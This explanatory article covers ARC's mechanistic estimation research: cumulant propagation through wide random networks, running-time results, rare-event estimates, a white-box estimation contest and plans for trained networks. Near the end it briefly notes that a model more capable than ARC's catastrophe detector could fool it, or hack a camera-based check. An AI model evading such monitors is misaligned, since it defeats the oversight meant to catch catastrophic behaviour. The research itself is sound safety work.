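Suppose we estimate from a simple argument that a network's average output is 0. We then run the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because we have found no structural reason to change our estimate of 0 for the other inputs. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation, but G may not output 1 until we give it that explanation.

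Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives the example of estimating what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and find 520 with an even number and 480 with an odd number. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%. If we instead presume that the numbers are evenly split and unrelated to each other, the surplus of 40 applies only to the numbers we checked, and the estimate is 50.000002%. We may still choose the 1,000 numbers at random, as long as we don't assume that the unchecked numbers resemble them.

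Winer also applies the rule to every part of the network. If someone derives the distribution of the activations in layer 4 from the weights, draws 100 samples from it, and finds two later neurons correlated in those samples, the rule does not allow them to conclude that the neurons are correlated in general. He wants to divide a network into pieces that are too simple to be deceptive and too unrelated to act together.

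ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and says that its researchers agree well enough about particular cases to work without one. But ARC's own algorithm is a borderline case for some activation functions, because it calculates a one-dimensional average by evaluating the function at 100 fixed points. ARC concedes that this is arguably not mechanistic and leaves the question to future work. Until someone settles such cases, nobody can prove or refute the principle as a whole, although one can prove that a particular algorithm is as accurate as sampling.

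ARC began with problems that have random parameters but no learned ones, so there is no structure to explain. One is to estimate the probability that a random vector is at an angle of at most 90 degrees to each of k given random vectors. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes an estimator that adds these k conditions one at a time and, after each, replaces the result with a simpler function that keeps what matters most for the final answer. Similar methods roughly match or outperform sampling for counting the solutions of random logic formulas, but are further behind for the permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s.

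### Means, covariances and higher cumulants

For neural networks, ARC uses cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure what means, variances and covariances leave out. For example, let X and Y each be +1 or −1 at random, and let Z be their product. The means and covariances are all 0, but the third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is 1, because any two of the variables determine the third.

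In general, the average of a product is a sum over all the ways of dividing its variables into groups, with one cumulant for each group. For three variables this gives

E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z)

A Gaussian distribution's cumulants of order three and above are all zero, so tracking only the means and covariances of the activations amounts to treating them as Gaussian.

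We can calculate by hand what one neuron does to a Gaussian input. Suppose the input has mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The mean of the output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The mean of the squared output is 0.5, since only the positive half of the bell curve contributes. The variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. The output is no longer Gaussian, and its third-order cumulant is about 0.33 because it has a long tail on the right and none on the left.

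Now take two such neurons whose inputs have a correlation of 0.6. A third neuron subtracts the second output from the first and applies ReLU again. To estimate its mean output, we need the variance of the difference:

- If we ignore the correlation, the variance is 2 × 0.341 = 0.682. A Gaussian with this variance and mean 0 gives an estimate of 0.329.
- ARC's approximation for the covariance of the two outputs is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, where 0.5 is the average slope of ReLU. The variance falls to 0.382 and the estimate to 0.246.

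The true mean is 0.178. With the exact covariance, 0.180, the estimate would be 0.227, so most of the remaining error comes from treating the difference as Gaussian. The difference is actually 0 about 35% of the time, when both neurons are off. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of outputs instead of two, and sums of many small contributions are usually close to Gaussian. ARC's method therefore works best for wide networks.

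### From layer to layer

The full algorithm applies the same reasoning to every neuron at once and tracks cumulants up to some order K:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input. For standard normal inputs, each variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights. This step is exact, because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow directly from those of its terms. With W for the weights and Σ for the table of covariances, for example, the new covariances are WΣWᵀ.
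3. Apply the activation function, using an approximation for the new cumulants.
4. Repeat the last two steps for each layer, and return the means at the output.

The approximation in step 3 relies on Hermite polynomials, a series of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables. They turn a function with a sharp corner, such as ReLU, into a sum of smooth terms. For a standard normal input z, the sum begins

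ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1)

Each term contributes separately to the covariance of two neurons. If their inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ, the covariance of their outputs is

0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …

The algorithm for K = 2 keeps only the first term. In a random network of width 256, two different neurons typically have a correlation of around 0.06, so the second term is about 2% of the first. The omitted terms matter less in wider networks.

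But the correlation of a neuron with itself is always 1, so the first term alone gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, and the error is just as large in a wide network as in a narrow one. ARC solves this by also applying the expansion to powers of the activation function. For K = 2, this means calculating the mean of the squared output directly, as in the one-neuron example. When K is odd, the algorithm also tracks a single number that summarises the cumulants of the next order. Without these two corrections, the error stops shrinking as the network gets wider, and the method can no longer match sampling.

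Higher orders take much more compute. A network of width n has n means, n² covariances and n³ third-order cumulants, so a width of 256 gives about 17 million third-order cumulants. But from the third order on, the cumulants have a compact form with about n times fewer numbers, and every step of the algorithm preserves this form.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits in 2022, and other researchers tracked means and covariances through neural networks before ARC's work in 2026. ARC extended the method to any order and worked out how fast the error shrinks.

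### The running time

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron receives a weighted sum of all the activations in the previous layer. Each network has n inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons, and n outputs. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard normal. The algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates its mean outputs over these inputs. Most theory about wide random networks, including Dunbar and Aaronson's, instead keeps the inputs fixed and averages over the weights.

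One run of the network takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version of their algorithm needs no more than this, up to constant factors, and that the version with the compact form needs only n/ε². For a width of 256 and ε² = 1/65,536, sampling takes 65,536 runs, or about 4.3 billion operations per layer, whereas n/ε² is about 17 million. The algorithm's larger constant factors reduce this advantage.

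The proof requires the number of layers to stay fixed as the width grows and the activation functions to be polynomials. This excludes ReLU, although the researchers expect the result to extend to it. The tolerance ε can shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, because otherwise K would have to keep growing. The faster running time also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². The guarantee is an average over random weights, so the error can be much larger for an unusual network.

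### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues then tested the algorithm on ReLU networks. They ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to get nearly exact answers for comparison. They measured compute in floating-point operations, meaning additions and multiplications.

For networks with a width of 256 and four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm were more accurate than sampling across compute budgets spanning a factor of ten million. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that they sometimes reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a factor of 1,000. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard method that spreads the sample inputs more evenly over the space, improved sampling by a factor of at most about ten.

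With eight hidden layers, the compact version did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The researchers conjecture that the method's mean squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly fit this. Sampling's error does not grow with depth. The method also does badly in narrow networks, where raising K can make the estimate worse.

Counting operations also makes the algorithm look better than it currently is in practice. The program performs many redundant calculations, which Wu and colleagues left out of the count because better software could avoid them. It also spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which they implemented inefficiently. The algorithm still outperformed sampling for networks with two hidden layers when compute was measured in seconds on a graphics processor, but it often did worse for deeper networks.

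### Rare events

Sampling works worst for rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a million, a few thousand samples will almost certainly contain no examples of it. Always guessing zero would give a smaller mean squared error than sampling, because the occasional set of samples that contains an example greatly overestimates the probability.

To create rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output is a probability. They compared cumulant propagation for K = 3 with 5,695 sampling runs, which used about as much compute. Sampling was worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities of about two in a million. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly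 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,700. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

Third-order cumulants matter a great deal for tail probabilities. A standard normal variable is greater than 3 with a probability of 0.135%. If a variable has the same mean and variance but a third-order cumulant of 0.1, the usual first correction raises this probability to 0.194%, an increase of more than 40%. The same correction does not change the mean output of a ReLU applied to that variable.

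Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had studied rare outputs of language models in 2025, and some of their methods extrapolated from samples of the activations. Wu and colleagues included a similar method among their alternatives, which estimates the mean and variance of the last neuron's input from samples, then calculates how often a Gaussian with that mean and variance would exceed 3. This was better than plain sampling for rare events. Adding the third-order cumulant improved it further, but calculating the cumulants from the weights was better still.

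### Training on an estimate

Developers usually train a network by running it on a small batch of examples, measuring the error, and adjusting the weights to reduce it. This training does not account for a disastrous event that never occurs in any batch. ARC hopes to instead adjust the weights to reduce a mechanistic estimate of the error, which can account for events that have never occurred.

Wu and colleagues tried this in a very small case. They trained a student network with hidden layers of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network with hidden layers of width 16. For the estimate, they treated the two as one large network, in which both halves receive the same input, and propagated means and covariances through it. The expected squared difference between outputs A and B is then

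(E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The student partly learned to imitate the teacher, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on batches of 36 examples, which used about the same compute. One possible reason is that the errors of random batches tend to cancel out over many steps, whereas a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction at each step. The student's weights also stop being random as soon as it starts to learn, so the guarantees no longer apply.

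### A contest over deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC announced a contest, run with the competition platform AIcrowd, to improve on ARC's algorithms. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the mean activations in its last layer within a fixed compute budget. According to AIcrowd's contest page, contestants may use any method, including sampling, but the organisers expect the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

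In Phase 1, the networks had a width of 256 and 32 layers, and the budget was enough for about 65,000 runs. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to a width of 1,024 and 16 layers, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This lowers the ratio L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, so if the conjecture about depth is right, the error for K = 3 should shrink by a factor of about 500. When Phase 2 opened, the organisers were still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on new networks. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026.

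Participants' measurements help explain the result of Phase 1. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey that a participant compiled with the help of a language model, covers the methods that contestants published. One contestant found that each doubling of the number of layers multiplied the error of ARC's algorithm for K = 3 by a larger factor, rising from 3.1 to 11.8, and that the algorithm was unstable at 32 layers. Another found that multiplying the K = 2 estimate by 0.992 removes about two thirds of its squared error, which makes it as good as K = 3 at this depth with a 500th of the compute. Nobody has derived the factor of 0.992 from the theory. The leading contestants published nothing, so the survey may not include the best methods.

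*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), a published entry, runs the network on a fixed set of inputs instead of random ones. These networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output, and averaging over directions is enough. The entry uses 66,048 directions, chosen so that their average is exact for every polynomial up to degree five. It scored 4.2 times better than the organisers' sampling reference. The method uses the symmetry of the inputs, but it gets information about the weights only by running the network.

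Cumulant propagation can also make sampling more accurate. If we know the true mean activations in an early layer from the weights, and the activations in our sample are slightly too high on average, we can correct the final estimate accordingly. According to the survey, one contestant reduced the error by a factor of 2.4 by doing this with the sixth layer. The success of sampling in Phase 1 does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a good mechanistic estimator exists. However, nobody has found one for random networks whose depth grows with their width.

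### Networks that have learned something

Cumulant propagation may not work at all for trained networks, which are the ones developers want to know about. For example, a trained network might compute whether an even number of 20 features are present. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, the result is statistically independent of any 19 of them. An algorithm that tracks cumulants up to order 4 would therefore treat the result as unrelated to the features. Such a relationship is extremely unlikely in a random network, but training can create one if it is useful.

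ARC proposes to solve this by giving the estimator advice, an explanation of which high-order relationships to track. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. For the inductive step, another algorithm would update the advice each time training changes the weights. The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doubts that this works quite as stated, because the important structure may appear only after the network has transformed its weights in some complicated way.

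In another version of the principle, which ARC calls "train and explain", the explaining algorithm observes the whole training run and may use about as much compute as training does. This would roughly double the total compute, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

Winer's reason for observing training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If the weights of a finished network could hide an algorithm in this way, no analysis of the weights would reveal it. An observer who sees the network learn each fact can add that fact to the advice before anything hides it. This is a worst-case argument, and nobody has shown that ordinary training hides algorithms this way. The argument also implies that ARC's plan may not work for a finished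 network whose training nobody recorded.

The estimator may have to use some advice that it can't verify. Suppose the training procedure tries many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. Someone who observed the training would know that this average is unusually high by luck, but no structure in the weights would prove it. ARC accepts unverified advice because the estimates only have to be accurate on average over training runs.

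The trained case that ARC describes in most detail is a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and only the second is trained. The advice lists the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC found that these coefficients fit in the advice, and thinks an algorithm could learn them during training. But calculating the average output from them requires an infinite sum. In 2025 ARC could approximate that sum only if the hidden layer was enormously wide compared with the input. When ARC announced the contest in 2026, it still called estimation for trained networks challenging "even for tiny models".

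Real inputs are a further difficulty, and Winer proposes learning about them from samples while learning about the network only from its weights. This can also be more accurate than plain sampling. Suppose we know that the inputs of a single ReLU neuron are Gaussian with variance 1, but we don't know that their mean is 0. If we estimate the neuron's average output by running it on T samples, the expected squared error is 0.341/T. If we instead use the samples only to estimate the mean of the inputs, and calculate the average output from that, the error is about 0.25/T. The gain is modest and depends on knowing that the inputs are Gaussian.

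### Compute and probabilities without the human model

Christiano's 2021 algorithm and the matching sampling principle both measure an explanation by the compute needed to use it, and both require it to reproduce certain probabilities. The 2021 algorithm searches for the explanation that uses the least compute while reproducing the probabilities people expect. The matching sampling principle instead requires the explanation to reproduce the probabilities of the network's actual behaviour within a fixed compute budget. It also limits the explanation's length, which the 2021 algorithm did not limit. Christiano checked his explanations by drawing samples from part of the network, but a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to generalise from such samples.

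The new approach has no model in human concepts and no correspondence. In the example of the room with two cells and a camera, an estimator could calculate from the AI model that the picture shows a cat 42.4% of the time, without any variable for a cat. To estimate how often a cat is actually there, the developers have to supply a function that decides whether there is one. If that function uses only the picture, someone can fool it by hacking the camera. ARC's catastrophe detector similarly uses only a model's outputs, and ARC acknowledges that a model more capable than the detector could find ways to fool it. Anomaly detection might prevent this, if ARC can get it to work.

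A good estimator would still be useful to someone who had a correspondence. The functions that read "dog", "cat" and "barking" from the activations are computations added to the network, so in principle one can estimate their averages in the same way. Dividing the probability that all three are on by the probability that "dog" and "cat" are both on gives the probability of "barking" when there is a dog and a cat. This would replace the sampling in Christiano's test, but the developers would still have to find the three functions.
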